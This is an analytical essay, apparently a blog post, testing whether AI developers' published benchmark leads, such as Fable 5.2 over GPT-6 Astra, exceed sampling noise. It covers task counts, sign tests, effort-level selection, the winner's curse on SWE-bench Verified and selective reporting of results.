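FrontierSWE v2 has the fewest tasks of any line with a published count. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* lists tasks such as rewriting the version-control program git in the language Zig, decoding speech from recordings of brain activity and training a weather forecasting model. A model has up to 20 hours for each task and is scored on it from 0% to 100%. The headline figure averages five runs of each task.

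Fable 5.2's 69.9% is therefore an average score, not a pass rate, so the table's figure of 870 tasks is higher than the number needed for significance. Anthropic's September card gives some idea of the spread for Fable 5.1, which averaged 0.57 out of 1 with a median task score of 0.56, scored above 0.8 in 38% of trials, and failed outright in 5%. If the task scores of Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra have a standard deviation of 30 points, the unpaired standard error of the gap is 30 × √(2/34), or 7.3 points, and the 4.4-point lead has a p-value of 0.55. Significance would then require about 360 tasks, which is still more than ten times the 34 in the test.

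For the gap to exceed sampling noise in a paired comparison, the per-task differences would need a standard deviation below about 13 points. That would require the two models' task scores to correlate above 0.90, which is high for models from different developers, even when each score averages five runs.

It would also help to know how many tasks each model won. Anthropic published such a count in September, when Fable 5.1 had the highest score on 22 of the 33 tasks for which every model had a score. It must therefore have beaten each rival on at least 22 tasks, and a 22 to 11 split has a p-value of 0.08 on a sign test. This is stronger evidence than the averages alone, since Claude Opus 5 was only 5 points behind on average. With 34 tasks, Fable 5.2 would have to beat GPT-6 Astra on at least 24 for the p-value to fall below 0.05.

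### Chartography

Fable 5.2's lead on Chartography, a test of reading specialised charts, is about one task in 100. No plausible correlation between the models' results would make it significant. Fable 5.1's score without tools changed by more than that, from 42.6% in the September card to 44.8% in the November table, although the model was the same. Anthropic may have changed the test or its grading, but noise between trials could also explain the difference. If half the variance is within tasks, two five-run averages for the same model would typically differ by about 2 points.

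### Lines without a usable count

The remaining five lines have an outside rival but no count for the version that Anthropic used.

| Line | New Claude model | Best outside rival | Gap | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo Sim | 64.9% | GPT-6 Astra, 29.8% | +35.1 points | 14 |
| Remote Labor Index | 41.3% | GPT-6 Astra, 20.8% | +20.5 | 37 |
| OSWorld 2.1, offline set | 89.3% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 81.5% | +7.8 | 160 |
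| AutomationBench | 51.4% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 53.9% | −2.5 | 3,060 |
| CyScenarioBench | 76.3% | GPT-6 Cyber, 61% | +15.3 | none would be enough |

On CyScenarioBench, each laboratory's score comes from different tasks, so the gap can't be tested however many there were.

RoboDojo Sim tests control of a simulated two-armed robot, and the Remote Labor Index tests paid freelance work. The normal approximation is unreliable with only 14 and 37 tasks. Under Fisher's exact test, the leads would be significant with about 25 and 50 tasks, respectively. Benchmarks rarely have fewer tasks than that, so both leads are very probably larger than sampling noise. Anthropic ran RoboDojo Sim itself, so the size of that lead may also depend on Anthropic's setup. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, singles out the Remote Labor Index result as a large and important gain over Opus 5.5, which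 scored 21.3%, but finds that gains across the benchmarks vary from minimal to large.

OSWorld 2.0 had 108 tasks, and the offline set of version 2.1 may have fewer. The table reports a partial score, which gives credit for completed steps. If task scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, the 7.8-point lead has a p-value of 0.02 with 108 tasks and 0.10 with 54. Without per-task results, whether this lead is significant could therefore depend on the missing task count.

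AutomationBench is the only line where another company's model scored highest. Zapier, which makes software that connects apps, built it to test whether an agent can carry out a business workflow. The agent works in a simulated company with 47 apps, where it has to find the right functions, follow the company's written policies and ignore planted distractions. It passes a task only if every check on the final state of the apps succeeds.

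The leaderboard uses a private set of tasks, and Anthropic doesn't give its size. Artificial Analysis uses 657 tasks in its own version. If the private set is equally large, Gemini 4 Carbon's 2.5-point lead has a p-value of 0.36, so it is no better established than Fable 5.2's narrow leads. The lead would be significant only if the correlation between the two models' results were above 0.79. At a correlation of 0.45, the test would need about 1,700 tasks for the lead to be significant.

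On the three lines that list no other developer's model, Fable 5.2's closest competitor is Opus 5.5. If the scores are pass rates, its leads of 8.3 points on the security test CVE Rediscovery and 9.8 points on the search test WANDR would each need about 140 tasks to exceed sampling noise. Its 2.5-point lead in protein design would need about 1,660.

### Choosing the effort level with the best score

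Most scores in the table come from each model's highest effort level, but Fable 5.2's 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0 comes from its second-highest, "xhigh". *Claude Fable 5.2* (Aleinikov, 2026) reports a score of 45.7% at the highest level, "max". A task cost $44.70 on average at max and $14.19 at xhigh.

If GPT-6 Astra's 42.8% comes from its own highest level, as the table's note implies, the lead at equal settings would be 2.9 points instead of 6.3. The smaller lead would need about 2,250 tasks to be significant, compared with 480 for the published lead.

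More reasoning can cause a real drop in score on this benchmark. Anthropic explains in the September card that FrontierCode fails any change to a file outside the scope of the task, even a helpful one. At high effort, Fable 5.1 more often added small unrequested changes, such as a comment in a neighbouring file, so its score on version 1.1 peaked at medium effort although it solved more of the underlying problems at higher levels. If Fable 5.2's drop has the same cause, xhigh is the better setting. Customers can also choose xhigh, and it costs them less than a third as much as max.

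But noise could produce the same pattern. Franzen reports that Fable 5.2 scored almost the same at "high", the level below xhigh, as Opus 5.5 did at max (45.5%). Fable's score therefore rises by about 3.5 points from high to xhigh and falls by about as much from xhigh to max. If half the variance is within tasks, then with three trials on each of 132 tasks, noise between trials gives each score a standard error of √(0.25 × 0.5 / 396), or 1.8 points. Three equally good settings would typically span about 1.7 standard errors, or 3.0 points, which is close to the observed spread.

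If the three effort settings performed equally well, the highest score would be about 1.5 points too high on average. The best estimate for all three would be their mean, 46.8%, and the lead over GPT-6 Astra would be 4.0 points. If effort affects the score, the bias is smaller. The bias also partly cancels if the rival's score is the best of several. Epoch AI charts every model on FrontierCode 1.1 that way, and OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra also reported the maximum at any effort level.

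A developer could avoid this bias by using half the tasks to choose the effort level and reporting the score on the other half, or by fixing the level before the test. Publishing the scores at every level would at least let readers see how much the choice matters.

### The winner's curse on SWE-bench Verified

Picking the best effort level is a small case of the winner's curse, in which a top score tends to be a little too high because it is partly luck. *SOTA or Luck?* (November 2026) measures the effect on a large scale, using 173 entries' results on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Most entries combine a model with a harness. In its February 2026 snapshot, two entries tied for first at 79.2%.

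The method is a form of resampling called the m-out-of-N bootstrap:

1. Draw 268 tasks at random from the 500, allowing repeats. (The number is 500 to the power of 0.9, rounded down.)
2. Rank all 173 entries by their scores on the drawn tasks.
3. Take the winner of that draw and subtract its score on all 500 tasks from its score on the drawn ones. The difference is usually positive, because an entry tends to win a draw that happens to suit it.
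4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by √(268/500), or 0.73, because scores on 268 tasks are noisier than scores on 500.

Each draw uses the same tasks for every entry, which preserves the correlation between models. The draws contain fewer than 500 tasks because many entries are nearly tied. An ordinary bootstrap would centre its draws on the small gaps observed in the original test, so an entry that scored high by chance would come out ahead too often. In smaller draws, the noise is larger than those gaps, and nearly tied entries swap places about as often as they would on a new test.

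The resulting inflation is 0.9 points, and correcting for it lowers the leaders' scores from 79.2% to 78.3%. The order is also uncertain. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the same draws, and the third-placed entry came first in 26.4%.

The method forms tiers by giving each entry an interval of ranks that contains at least 80% of its results, then going down the list and adding entries to a tier as long as all their intervals share at least one rank. The top tier has 13 entries with these intervals and 24 with 95% intervals, the usual level elsewhere.

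The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and 7 of those gains were smaller than the 0.9-point inflation. This comparison is only approximate, because the previous record was also a winner's score, so part of the inflation cancels in the gain. The 0.9-point estimate is also for the crowded leaderboard of February 2026, and fewer entries were competing for the earlier records.

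A direct test leads to the same conclusion about the seven small gains, though. One task is worth 0.2 points, so if the scores come from single runs, a gain below 0.9 points is at most four tasks. A difference of four tasks can't be significant under McNemar's exact test, however the two entries' failures overlap. For larger gains, the test is stricter than the inflation estimate. At a correlation of 0.5, two entries near 79% would have to differ by about 3.6 points for the gap to be significant.

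Two checks suggest that the correction works on average. The first randomly splits the tasks in each of 14 benchmarks in half 200 times, ranks the models on one half and scores them again on the other. The winner's score was off by an average of 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after it. These errors are larger than they would be on a full benchmark because scores from half the tasks are noisier. The second check uses 100 simulated benchmarks with known true scores, modelled on SWE-bench Verified. On average, the winner's score was 1.41 points too high before the correction and 0.21 after it.

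The 0.9 is approximate. A separate analysis in the paper gives 1.12 points with ordinary resampling, 1.20 when each draw keeps the mix of code repositories roughly fixed, and 1.16 when tasks from the same repository are drawn together. The simulated inflation was larger still. The method treats the published answers as fixed, so it omits the noise from rerunning the models, and it may correct too much when real differences are about as large as the noise.

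The inflation falls with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes about four times as many tasks. Among the 14 benchmarks, the two with only 50 tasks had the largest corrections for the top score, 3.1 and 3.9 points. Anthropic's launch table compares at most five models on a line, which means less inflation than on a leaderboard with 173 models. But three of its lines have only 34, 70 and 91 tasks, and a developer can select among effort levels and benchmarks as well as models.

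### Whether many small leads add up

A defender of the table could accept all this and reply that chance should favour the rivals on about half the lines. If the new models were no better than their competitors, leading on at least 13 of 15 lines would be as likely as getting at least 13 heads in 15 coin tosses, which has a probability of (105 + 15 + 1) / 32,768, or 0.004. Including equally lopsided results in the rivals' favour gives a two-sided p-value of 0.007.

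This is a reasonable argument, and it gets stronger when we also count the sizes of the leads. On the five lines in the first table that are not individually significant, Fable 5.2's unpaired leads over GPT-6 Astra are 1.0, 0.9, 2.0, 0.4 and 0.4 standard errors. Stouffer's method adds these and divides by the square root of five, which gives 2.1 and a p-value of 0.04. Together, the five leads are significant, even with standard errors that are probably too large.

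The result of the sign test depends on which lines and rivals go into it:

| Comparison | Lines led | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| All lines, as Franzen counts them | 13 of 15 | 0.007 |
| Best outside rival on each line | 11 of 12 | 0.006 |
| GPT-6 Astra only | 11 of 11 | 0.001 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon only | 7 of 8 | 0.07 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon only, AA-Briefcase counted once | 6 of 7 | 0.13 |
| Best outside rival, plus three OpenAI tests counted as losses | 11 of 15 | 0.12 |

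Gemini 4 Carbon has no score on seven of the 15 lines, including robotics and Humanity's Last Exam, so the table can't show that the new models beat Carbon as broadly as they beat GPT-6 Astra.

The lines are also related. The two AA-Briefcase lines grade work on the same projects, and FrontierCode and FrontierSWE both test programming. A model that is good at long coding jobs tends to win several of these lines, so 12 lines provide less evidence than 12 independent coin tosses.

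The most serious weakness is that Anthropic chose which lines to include. Suppose two equally good models take 30 tests and each wins 15. A developer that reported 13 of its wins and 2 of its losses would produce a table just like this one. Nothing suggests that Anthropic selected results this crudely, but nine of the 14 lines in its September summary table are missing from the November launch table. One is the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, on which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten Fable 5.1 by 92.5% to 90.0%. Another is GDPval-AA, on which, as Mowshowitz notes, Opus 5.5 still leads Fable 5.2. There are good reasons to drop some of the others, such as SWE-bench Pro, which has many broken tasks.

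When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it highlighted three tests that aren't in Anthropic's table, with scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench. Those scores leave Fable 5.2 almost no room to do better than tie. Counting all three as losses for Fable 5.2, which is harsh, raises the p-value to 0.12. The sign test is therefore fairly good evidence that Fable 5.2 is better than GPT-6 Astra on the kind of work Anthropic chose to show, but much weaker evidence that it is better at AI work in general.

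The two developers' claims conflict on computer use. OpenAI's September launch page called GPT-6 Astra "the world's best computer use model". In Anthropic's November table, Astra scores 79.5% on OSWorld 2.1, below Carbon and all three Claude models, including Fable 5.1 at 83.5%.

### A reversed lead for GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra later in November, too late for Anthropic's table. It scored higher than Fable 5.2 on at least one broad test, GDPx, which has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law, biology and quantitative trading. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 19.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 16.4% for Fable 5.2 and 10.9% for Gemini 4 Carbon.

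OpenAI's 2.9-point lead on GDPx is not statistically significant, although Kan and colleagues call the company "the current king of GDPx". The lead has an unpaired standard error of at most 3.8 points and a p-value of 0.44. To reach significance, a paired test would need the two models' results to have a correlation of about 0.85, and an unpaired test would need about 1,340 tasks. Safety classifiers also lower both models' scores in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, perhaps by different amounts.

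Kan and colleagues also describe GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 as "decisively above all other models". Astra's 8.4-point lead over Carbon is significant even without per-task results (p = 0.02). Fable's 5.5-point lead over Carbon is not significant without them (p = 0.10), but it would be if the two models' per-task results had a correlation above 0.31. Every correlation in *Legal Research Bench* is higher than that.
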